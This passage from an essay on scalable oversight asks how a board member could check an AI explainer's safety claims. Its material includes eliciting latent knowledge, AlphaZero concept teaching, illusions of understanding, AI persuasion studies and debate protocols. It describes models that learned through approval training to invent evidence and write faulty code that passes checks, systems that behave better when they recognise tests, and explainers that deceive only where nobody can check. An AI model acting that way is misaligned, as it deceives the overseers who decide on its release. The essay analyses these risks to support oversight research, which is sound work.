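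Christiano and colleagues also give two reasons for hope. The first is that examining a finished model may be far easier than discovering for ourselves what it contains. They imagine aliens giving us the program that simulates our universe. Finding its rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the running program to examine, we might match its parts to familiar things in a few years, and the right match might suddenly "click into place". The second is that we could ask the reporter about many related situations and penalise contradictions. A human simulator would have to keep all its answers consistent, which might take more computation than telling the truth. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a dishonest reporter could still appear consistent with little computation, but admit that their argument for this is far from conclusive.

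Christiano put the chance that a solution meeting this standard exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. At the end of 2022 the researchers were still treating the problem as open. Researchers have made some progress on easier versions. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to give wrong answers whenever the name Bob appeared in the question. The team could usually still read the right answer from the models' internal activity, even for questions harder than those used to develop the method. But the team had trained in the errors and knew the right answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work for knowledge that people lack.

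In the vault example, the explainer also has less to teach. The person needs to understand what it means for the diamond to be gone, which is easy, but not how it disappeared. Similarly, the board member may never understand how a system would get past a network's defences, but she can understand the answer to "Would it do so for a customer who asked?" If she could be sure the answer was honest, she wouldn't need most of the technical teaching to decide her vote.

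### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero found

Chess can be used to test whether people can learn an AI system's own ideas. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any person. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers found many human chess concepts in its internal activity. This is encouraging evidence that an AI system's concepts can overlap with people's, at least in a game where the pieces, rules and goal are the same for everyone.

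In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned and people hadn't. They compared AlphaZero's internal activity for the continuations it preferred with its activity for worse ones it had considered, and searched for a simple pattern that separated the two. They treated each such pattern as a concept. They then collected positions in which the same pattern distinguished AlphaZero's plan from worse plans, and turned them into puzzles.

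They kept only concepts that were both teachable and novel. To test teachability, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in these positions, trained it on some of the puzzles and checked whether it improved on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To count as novel, a concept had to fit the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in games between human grandmasters, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Four grandmasters, all among the top 0.004% of ranked players, then each studied three or four of the concepts that were left.

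First they solved four puzzles for each concept. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations, but without a verbal explanation or a name for the concept. Finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
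| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gave the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, or 7 out of 16. Either way, the grandmaster solved just one more puzzle than before.

One of the concepts was a new combination of two things grandmasters already know about, provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. In an opening position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left the opponent's king more exposed. In one line of play, AlphaZero could then give up its queen for two lesser pieces and still stand better, while the same sacrifice would have lost without the pawn move. The grandmaster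 who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

### How much the grandmasters learned

Overall, the four solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. If each puzzle is treated as independent, the 95% range for the improvement is about 4 to 40 percentage points. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because with eight rises, three ties and two falls averaging 0.85, it should be at least 0.3. An improvement is still more likely than not, but its size is very uncertain.

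A more serious weakness is the lack of a control group. No grandmasters solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's continuations in between, or after seeing continuations from unrelated positions. The grandmasters may have improved because they had warmed up, because the second set happened to be easier, or because they had learned to expect strange answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this last possibility, though they think players this strong would be less affected because they routinely look for unobvious moves. They did include a comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from positions that illustrated a concept. A similar comparison with people would have made the main result far more convincing.

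The study counted a move as correct only if AlphaZero had chosen it. A grandmaster's score could therefore be too low if they found a different move of equal strength, or too high if they had only learned to guess what a computer would play. Schut and colleagues say in the earlier version of their paper that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then played something else, so some may have learned more than their scores suggest. Their chess ratings would be better evidence, because a player who has learned something useful should win more games, but a rating would take many games to change.

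One concept involved giving up a pawn to gain space. A grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before the lesson, but missed it in another puzzle afterwards. The grandmaster had considered AlphaZero's move in the second puzzle and rejected it, fearing that the opponent would keep the extra pawn. Grandmasters learn early to value pieces and king safety, and AlphaZero gives these less weight. An explainer may therefore have to weaken an expert's habits as well as add new ideas. A director from retail has no habits about network security to weaken, but she also lacks the knowledge needed to understand new ideas about it.

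That knowledge probably explains why a few bare examples were enough. The grandmasters could see for themselves why the pawn move mattered, much as the ideal learner in the theory of teaching can draw every conclusion from an example. A beginner seeing the same continuation would notice only that someone had given away a queen. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because they suspected that only people at the limit of human chess knowledge could go beyond it. They say that other learners may need different teaching.

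The way the researchers selected concepts also made success more likely. Some of the 97.6% they discarded may have been trivial or useless, but others may have been valuable and hard to teach. The study suggests that the best players can learn some of what AlphaZero discovered, but it can't show what share of AlphaZero's strength comes from such ideas.

Professional Go players offer evidence on a larger scale. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a Go program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million of their moves from 1950 to 2021. Quality improved markedly after AlphaGo beat the leading player Lee Sedol in 2016, and players tried more new moves. Here too a program judged the play, and players may have memorised some of its openings without understanding them. But they also had years to study, practice partners and a strong incentive to learn, all of which the grandmasters in the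 chess experiment lacked.

Few subjects have been suitable for such experiments. *Preparing for superintelligent AI tutors*, a short project note, points out that the AI has to be better than people at the task, and names chess as one of the few obvious candidates. Advanced mathematics may now be another, since OpenAI's claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, gives mathematicians something to learn from an AI system.

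### Teaching through conversation

The grandmasters couldn't ask AlphaZero questions, so a player who wondered why his own move was worse had to work it out from the continuation on the screen. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try moves and see AlphaZero's replies. Been Kim, who worked on the chess study, went further with several colleagues in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025).

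In their proposal, the AI uses its estimate of what the user knows to offer clarifications before she asks for them and suggest questions she hasn't thought of. It aims for what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development, the tasks a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. For a chess player who understands sacrifices but struggles with slower plans, it might write a series of puzzles that introduce a new concept, and adjust them according to the player's answers.

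Kim and colleagues also suggest inventing words. If an AI system's idea of a "good" answer differs from ours, calling both "good" will mislead us, so a new word for the system's idea could help people discuss it. This modest remedy for mismatched ontologies works only if the idea is coherent enough for someone to learn how to use the word. The explainer can test this by showing the user new cases and asking which ones the word applies to.

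A superintelligent explainer might still be unable to explain its own behaviour. Native speakers of a language produce correct sentences but have trouble stating the rules they follow, and Kim and colleagues think that language models similarly have little insight into why they do well in some cases and badly in others. They hope conversation would help here too, because a person could ask what the model would do in an imagined case and the two could work out the pattern together. Since an AI's sincere account of its own behaviour could be wrong, the board member would need test results to compare it with.

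The proposal also assumes that the AI is cooperative. When the stakes are high and a model might deceive, Kim and colleagues recommend examining its internal workings directly. They add that a model's picture of its user can change the model's behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.

The danger is greater than that suggests, because a good teacher and a human simulator need much of the same knowledge. To explain the missing tools in the safety tests, the AI has to predict what the board member will conclude from each sentence. It can use the same predictions to find an account that will satisfy her, whether or not it is true. If the AI knows she has never heard that systems can recognise tests, it can teach her about this or rely on her not asking. Better teaching skills make both easier, and the conversation may not show her which one the AI is doing.

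Kim and colleagues describe one way to make deception harder. Researchers would question a model while altering its internal workings, for instance by switching off a connection and asking the model to explain the effect. A lying model would have to keep its story consistent with evidence the researchers could see for themselves. The board member couldn't do this herself, so engineers would have to do it before the briefing, and she would depend on their account of the result.

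## Explanations that feel clear but mislead

People usually judge whether they have understood something by how clear it feels. The feeling often comes with real understanding, but either can occur without the other. If a false account feels clear to the board member, she may stop asking questions too early.

### Thinking we know how things work

People overrate their understanding even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested this with everyday objects such as zips and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items. Next they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation,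 and rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. They hadn't forgotten anything in the meantime, so their first ratings were probably too high. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overrated themselves less on film plots, facts such as national capitals, and procedures such as cooking pasta, so a general loss of confidence from being tested can't explain the whole effect.

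One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can mean either. Someone who asks it about a wireless speaker wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. A board member who drafts letters with the company's AI system every day may feel that she knows how it works.

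Having an explainer at hand could make this worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. The board member can ask her explainer anything, so she may not notice how little she knows until a colleague questions her in the boardroom.

### Smooth lessons and easy texts

A well-delivered lesson can make people feel they have learned more than they have. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, compared two ways of teaching 149 physics students at Harvard. In the lecture, an instructor solved example problems as fluently as possible while the students listened and filled in the answers. In the active class, students tried each problem in small groups before the instructor gave them the same solution. Both classes used the same handouts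 and slides. The researchers randomly divided the students into two groups, which swapped methods for the second topic.

After each class, the students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials. They scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. In interviews, 15 of 17 students said the active classes felt disjointed. Students who found the instructor effective, by which they mostly meant clear, organised and smooth, also felt they had learned more.

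Other studies suggest that the size and even the direction of this effect depend on the learners. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But the medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt they had learned more from active teaching. They already had degrees and a year of medical school, which may have helped them judge their own learning. Deslauriers and colleagues found that students who knew more physics at the start judged their learning more accurately. The board member starts with almost no technical knowledge, so her impression is probably a poor guide to how much she has learned.

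Easy texts can have a similar effect. In *When science becomes too easy*, Lisa Scharrer and colleagues (2017) had lay people read real science articles, some written for the public and some for experts. Alex Fradera, writing for the British Psychological Society, reports 73 participants with an average age of 34 and varied educational backgrounds. After reading the popular articles, they agreed more with the claims and felt more confident in their own judgement of them. They were also less keen to consult someone more knowledgeable, according to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*.

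Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* objected that the sample was small. Some of this confidence may also have been reasonable, because people who can follow an article can usually judge it better than people who can't. It is worrying, though, that readers became less interested in expert advice after reading articles that contained only limited information. Similarly, a director who has just had an easy-to-follow briefing may see no reason to ask for a second opinion.

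### What simplification removes

Every explanation leaves something out. As Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, any event has many causes, which produce it only under certain conditions, and nobody can list them all. An omission matters to the board if including the missing part would change the vote.

Suppose the testers sent the AI system 1,000 requests for help with a break-in, with no outside tools available to it. The board decided in advance that it can accept a system that helps with up to 3% of such requests. The explainer could describe the result in three ways.

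| What the board member hears | Vote it supports |
|---|---|
| The system refuses to help with break-ins. | Release it to everyone |
| In tests without outside tools, it refused 98% of requests. | Release it with tools switched off |
| In tests without outside tools, it refused 980 of 1,000 requests. It seemed to recognise 600 of them as tests and helped with 3 of those. It helped with 17 of the other 400, and the testers disagree about why. | Postpone the vote until the testers know why |

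The first version leaves out that the system had no tools. Once she knows this, she can see that she has no evidence about customers who would connect the system to their email, so she should no longer release it to everyone.

The second version leaves out an exception. When the system did not seem to recognise a test, it helped with 4.25% of requests, which is over the board's limit. That figure is based on only 17 requests that the system helped with, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 7%.

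The testers also disagree about what explains the difference. One thinks the system behaves better when it recognises a test, in which case customers will see something like the 4.25%. Another thinks the 600 requests were cruder, which made them easier to refuse and to recognise as tests. If she is right and customers send a similar mix of requests, the overall rate will stay near 2%. The testers could find out by rewriting the crude requests to look like ordinary customers' messages and running them again. So it makes sense to postpone the vote, but the board member would see no reason to if she had heard only the second version.

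A longer version isn't always better. The explainer could add who wrote the requests and which week the tests ran, and the decision-maker would still vote to postpone. But she can't tell from the first version whether it left out the dates or the missing tools, and that version is also the easiest of the three to follow.

### When clarity ends the inquiry

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The seductions of clarity* (2021) that people keep thinking about a subject while it confuses them and stop when it feels clear. This habit is sensible because we face far more information than we have time to examine, so we need a quick way to judge when we have looked into something enough. But anyone who can make a bad account feel clear can use the habit to stop us before we find the flaws.

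Nguyen then asks how someone could fake the feeling. When we really understand a subject, we can easily sort new cases, see connections between them, produce explanations and pass them on. A manipulator therefore offers a set of ideas that makes all of this feel easy. One of his examples is conspiracy theories, which let a believer explain any event as the work of the same hidden enemies. The manipulator has an advantage over an honest teacher, whose account has to fit the facts as well as feel clear.

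An explanation can mislead even when nobody intends it to. Nguyen's other example is the scores that institutions use to summarise complicated matters, such as the Human Development Index, which reduces the quality of life in a country to one number. An institution may have good reasons for producing such a score, but people can easily mistake knowing the number for understanding what it summarises. A refusal rate of 98% could have the same effect on a board. Refusal rates make two systems easy to compare, and a director who has compared them may feel no need to ask how the testers chose the requests.

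Nguyen presents this as a plausible hypothesis that would explain findings from psychology, sociology and history, and he doesn't claim to have proved it. The philosopher J. D. Trout holds that scientists should instead ignore the feeling and judge an explanation by whether its predictions come true. Nguyen replies that this suits a research community with generations to work in better than someone who has to make everyday decisions quickly. The board member is somewhere in between. She can't test everything in 40 hours, but she can check a few predictions against the test report, and the vote is important enough that she should.

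Her sense that the explanation is clear is also a poor sign that she has learned enough to vote. It depends on what she has already heard, and learning about the missing tools or the 17 failures could still reverse her decision.

### Explaining and persuading

An explainer that wants a non-expert to understand may sound the same as one that only wants her agreement. A good explanation should convince her only when the claim is true, whereas a persuader tries to convince her either way. One conversation may not show which she is dealing with, since either may convince her, but the difference shows up over many cases.

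In the earlier example, one AI system in ten was faulty. Releasing a faulty system meant a loss of 100, and needlessly holding back a sound one meant a loss of 5. The good explanation reassured the board member about 80% of sound systems and 10% of faulty ones. Suppose a skilled persuader instead reassures her about 95% of sound systems and 60% of faulty ones.

| | Good explanation | Persuader |
|---|---|---|
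| Chance of a fault once she is reassured | 1.4% | 6.6% |
| Correct votes out of 100 | 81 | 89.5 |
| Expected loss per vote | 1.9 | 6.2 |

She votes correctly more often with the persuader, because most systems are sound and it nearly always persuades her to release them. But she also releases six faulty systems per 100 votes instead of one. She would do better to hold back every system without listening, which would lose her 4.5 per vote.

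An explainer can mislead her in this way without saying anything false. Suppose the testers ran 20 safety tests, and a sound system passes 19 of them while a faulty one passes 14. The explainer describes in detail five tests that the system passed. The explainer could do this truthfully whether the system was sound or faulty, so the five results are no evidence that the system is sound, and the chance of a fault is still 10%.

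If the five tests had instead been a random sample, a sound system would have passed them all 75% of the time and a faulty one about 13% of the time. Hearing of five passes would then reduce the chance of a fault to about 1.9%. The board member might hear the same words in both cases, but how much evidence they provide depends on how the tests were chosen. Checking each statement for accuracy would not reveal a biased choice.

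A board member who hears about only some of the tests can protect herself by asking how many there were and what happened in the others, but only if she knows there were others or thinks to ask. It would be safer for the board to have someone other than the explainer pick tests at random from the report, and to make the explainer discuss those.

### How AI explainers mislead people

An AI system can learn to persuade without anyone intending it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) examined the common method of training a language model on human approval. People judged a model's answers from before and after this training, with only a few minutes for each. The training made the model better at winning approval but no better at the tasks. People accepted the trained model's wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts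 and 18 points on programming. The model had learned, for example, to select or invent evidence for wrong answers and to write faulty programs that passed the simple checks people were likely to try.

These figures come from small models that are now old, so they don't describe current systems. But the same incentive exists whenever someone with little time rewards what looks right to them.

Length alone can also make an answer more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read an AI's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers chose questions on which the models were sometimes sure and sometimes unsure, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. Most participants lacked the knowledge to check the answers. With the models' ordinary explanations,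 participants overestimated how often the answers were correct. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

The participants in that experiment only had to judge an answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on how well AI systems change someone's mind when told to. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, argued about it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000.

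The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI systems raised it by a further 4.6 points. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have said at any point in their own conversations, but this didn't significantly improve their results. In another experiment, an AI raised far more money for a charity than professional fundraisers did.

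The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to short, slow messages, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

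People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were linked as closely as accurate ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. A board member may therefore leave a briefing feeling that she has learned a lot, with no sense of how much of it was true.

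These experiments differ from the board's case in important ways. The researchers had told the AI to persuade, and most policy questions have no agreed right answer, so the results don't show how often an AI would talk people into a false conclusion. The evidence linking persuasion to the number of claims is partly correlational, and the test of short, slow messages changed length and speed together. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that drop would come too late to help a director who votes the same afternoon.

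### Which remedies work against a dishonest explainer

Limiting the explainer to short messages at a human pace would at least stop it from overwhelming her with claims. Short messages can still include what matters, as the 40-word third version of the break-in result does. But the limit would make true claims less persuasive as well as false ones, and a dishonest explainer could still choose which few facts to mention.

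Asking the listener to explain the subject back makes her notice gaps in her understanding. The illusion of explanatory depth shrinks when people have to explain something, and later research suggests that just thinking about the subject doesn't have the same effect. Explaining it back corrects her confidence but doesn't add to what she knows, so the explainer still has to fill the gaps. It also gives little protection against a coherent lie. Nguyen's conspiracy theorist can explain his beliefs fluently in his own words, and the board member could do the same with a false account of why the system is safe. She would learn more by using the account to predict a result in the test report that the explainer hasn't mentioned, then looking it up.

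Telling people that a smooth lesson can mislead them may also help. Deslauriers and colleagues report that in a later course, one instructor spent 20 minutes on this at the start of the semester, and by the end over 65% of the students viewed active teaching more favorably. This course had no comparison group, and the students rated their own attitudes. The researchers also recommend an early test to show students how much they have actually learned. A board could test itself after the first hour of a briefing, but only with questions whose answers it can get without relying on the explainer.

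Showing people the best opposing case makes them more cautious. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), participants judged whether claims were true using passages found by a search, an AI's explanation, or AI-written arguments for both sides. When they misjudged a claim with this help, their average confidence was still above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those who read both sides were less confident than those who read the passages, whether they were right or wrong. More caution could still help the board, which loses far more from a faulty release than from a needless delay. But a dishonest AI that writes both cases can make the opposing one weak, so someone else has to write it. This is the idea behind debate between AI systems.

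Steyvers and colleagues found better evidence for stating uncertainty. They measured a model's internal confidence from the probability it gave to its own answer, then showed people explanations worded to match that confidence. People estimated the model's accuracy better and became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers chose the wording, though, and a dishonest explainer that chooses its own can sound certain about a weak result and doubtful about a damaging one. An outside measurement of its confidence is harder to fake, but the method suits a short answer much better than an hour's briefing on whether a system is safe.

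The remaining remedy is to train the explainer on whether people understand, instead of whether they approve. After each briefing, someone other than the explainer would test the listener on new cases with known answers, and the explainer would earn a reward only for the cases the listener got right. Inventing evidence would then usually reduce the explainer's reward, because it would lead the listener to wrong answers. There is little evidence on how well this works, partly because few studies of AI tutors measure learning.

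A test can also reward the explainer only where somebody knows the answers. An explainer that can recognize those cases could teach honestly in every test and still mislead the board about a new system, much as a human simulator gives truthful answers wherever people can check. Rewarding tested understanding should therefore help most against an explainer that misleads people because its training rewarded approval, and much less against one that intends to deceive the board and knows when nobody can check.

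## Accepting a claim without understanding it

The board member will have to take some of what her explainer tells her on trust, as the homeowner did when she switched off her boiler on an engineer's word. This can be reasonable if she has good reason to trust the source or can check the claim without understanding it.

### When relying on an expert is rational

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that if someone has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, she has good reasons to believe the claim herself. She doesn't need the expert's evidence, and might not understand it if she had it. Thinking for herself can be the less rational choice. A patient who diagnoses herself, for example, will usually get a worse answer than one who believes her doctor.

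Experts rely on each other in the same way. Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors that measured how long a type of subatomic particle lasts. No author had done all the work or had the skills to do it, so each had to trust the others. If knowing something required having all the evidence for it, nobody would have known the result. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something through other people's evidence, or the group knows it although no single member does.

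His argument requires the non-expert to have good reasons to believe that the expert is competent and honest. The homeowner had one in the engineer's licence, but the board member needs her own reasons to trust an AI.

### Choosing between experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice could use to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe: their arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and whether other experts agree with them. He was thinking of human experts, and some of this evidence is much weaker when the expert is an AI.

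A novice who can't judge technical premises might still notice, Goldman thought, that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. He accepted that answering every objection could show quick wits rather than knowledge. This test tells a novice very little about an AI explainer, since AI systems can argue fluently for almost anything and have out-persuaded champion debaters. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that bad mathematicians used to write badly too, which helped readers spot weak work, "but AI has broken that signal".

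Agreement among other experts is good evidence only if they reached their opinions at least partly independently. Suppose an AI reviewer approves 95% of sound systems and 30% of faulty ones, and that one system in ten is faulty. If the reviewer approves a system, the chance of a fault falls from 10% to 3.4%. If three independent reviewers of this quality all approve it, the chance falls to 0.35%. But if the board consults three copies of one model, and they always reach the same verdict, the chance is still 3.4%. The copies' answers may vary a little, so asking several can remove random errors, but not errors they all make.

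Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of test questions. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), an algebra paper written with AI help, reports that several separate AI reviews missed gaps in its arguments. The author found the gaps only when he had an AI translate the proof into a language that a computer could check.

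Credentials are other people's judgements of an expert. An AI has no degree or licence, but it has test scores and reports from outside evaluators. These apply only to the version of the model that was tested and the tasks in the test, so a high score in mathematics is weak evidence that the model can judge whether customers will misuse a product. The board also has to ask who issued the credential and whether the company paid for it.

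An expert's interests can bias what she says. The company that built the board's explainer may profit from the release. Training may have rewarded the explainer for winning approval, and no regulator will take away its licence if it misleads anyone. A second explainer from a competitor would have the opposite bias, since its maker gains if the board delays. If both explanations include the claim that the tests did not include outside tools, the board member can be more confident in it than if it came from two explainers from her own company.

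Goldman thought that a track record might be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but she can check whether the eclipse happens on the day. An AI's record can be better than any human expert's in one respect, because the company can give the same model hundreds of old cases overnight and count its mistakes. But showing that serious mistakes are rare takes many cases. Even if the explainer spotted the fault in all 300 faulty systems it was tested on, the board could only be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of them, and a company is unlikely to have records of 300 such systems. The record also covers only cases where somebody found out the truth, so even a human simulator could have an excellent one.

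AI may make human experts more valuable. The economist Filipe Campante argues that people will want someone who can judge the "expert-looking" material AI produces, because non-experts can't. He and his colleagues asked some readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. Afterwards, they trusted all news less, including that newspaper, but visited its website more than readers who hadn't done the exercise. A board in the same position might trust its human advisers less and still have more reason to pay for them.

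### People who can talk like experts

Some advisers can't do the technical work but can discuss it with the people who do. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this ability interactional expertise. Specialist journalists, research managers and some patients' advocates have it. They acquire it through long conversation with practitioners, who correct their mistakes.

Collins, who had spent decades studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, tested whether he could pass as one. In 2006 he and one of the physicists each answered seven questions about the field, and nine other physicists tried to tell which answers were whose. Seven of the nine couldn't decide, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist. Collins, Evans and their colleagues ran similar tests with other groups. Colour-blind people could pass as people with normal colour vision, because they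 had spent their lives among people who talk about colour. Few people without perfect pitch had spent much time talking with people who have it, so they couldn't pass as having it.

The board member can't get this expertise from a week's briefing, since Collins needed years to acquire it. But the company could appoint a director who already has it and would know which questions the engineers would rather not be asked.

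The tests also show that fluent conversation is weak evidence of practical ability. Collins could talk like a physicist without being able to build a detector. A language model learns from an enormous amount of such talk, so it may sound like a security engineer without being able to judge a security test as well as one. The board therefore needs some other way to check what the explainer says.

### How debate directs attention to one step

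Suppose the explainer's case for release has 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and the board member has time to check three. If she picks them at random, she has a 3% chance of finding the flaw. *AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second AI that earns its reward by convincing her that the first is wrong. If the second AI knows where the flaw is, it can point it out to her.

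The disputed step may be too long to check. The explainer then has to divide it into smaller steps, and the opponent chooses which of those to dispute. If each step is divided into ten, six rounds are enough to narrow an argument of a million small steps to one. The board member never sees most of the argument, but the explainer can't know in advance which part it will have to defend.

Chess shows why this might work. Proving that White can force a win may mean examining billions of possible replies. But a spectator who knows only what checkmate looks like can find out whether the claim is true by watching two perfect players play one game, because Black will choose the replies most likely to refute it.

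The board member still has to judge the disputed step correctly. An opponent facing a sound argument will look for the steps she is most likely to misunderstand. If she wrongly rejects such a step 10% of the time and the opponent can challenge three, she will reject a sound argument about 27% of the time. If both debaters are copies of one model, both may miss an error they share.

### What happened when people judged debates

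The first large experiments with human judges were discouraging. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people difficult questions about long texts that they had too little time to read properly. Some also saw arguments for two competing answers, one of them wrong. The arguments did not make people more accurate, even with a second round of replies.

Later experiments let the debate go on longer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, people who had read a story debated its meaning in front of judges who hadn't. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. The researchers attributed 46% of the mistakes after debates to errors by the honest debater, which better debaters could avoid. With a single adviser, 52% of the mistakes happened because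 the adviser had hidden the relevant evidence, and more skilful advisers would probably cause more of these mistakes.

Akbir Khan and colleagues then replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). People who hadn't read the story were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time with no help. The debaters could quote the story and the system marked each genuine quotation, so these judges could confirm evidence much more easily than people in a boardroom could.

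Two studies from 2025 tested debate on questions closer to real disputes and reached different conclusions about how much it helps. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Judges who heard two AI systems argue opposite sides were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than those who consulted a single system. People who began with sceptical views benefited less, but their judgements also became more accurate.

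In *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (2025), Gabriel Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage for the simple oversight methods they tested. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Seeing arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but not more accurate overall. In a second experiment, participants researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from a more optimistic earlier study and concluded that its participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the AI didn't, an advantage that shrinks as AI improves.

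A method that helps only when the AI is wrong may still suit the board, because a faulty release would do it so much harm. But the board shouldn't assume that hearing two AIs argue will make its decisions more accurate in general. The AI debaters in these experiments were also weaker than those of 2026, and the results don't show whether greater skill would help the honest side or the dishonest one.

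### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate relies on the opponent knowing where the argument goes wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described "obfuscated arguments", in which the opponent doesn't know this. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

For example, a quick calculation can show that a large number is not prime, meaning that it has divisors other than 1 and itself, without revealing any of those divisors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime. The debater splits the possible divisors into 100 ranges and says that each range contains none. At least one of those statements is false, but finding out which could take longer than the age of the universe. If exactly one is false, the honest opponent can only pick three ranges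 at random, and again has a 3% chance of including the right one.

If the board member rejects every long argument that the opponent calls flawed, she will reject sound ones too, because an opponent would call every argument flawed. If she instead accepts every argument in which the opponent can't find a flaw, a dishonest explainer can win by making the argument long enough. She also shouldn't reject an argument for its length alone, because true conclusions sometimes need long arguments.

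*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2025) suggests a way around this. One AI divides its claim into steps, and a second AI only has to estimate how likely each step is to be true. If the second AI suspects that one of 100 steps is wrong but doesn't know which, it can give each step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right. The first AI can win by showing that one of the estimates is wrong, but it can't do this if it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

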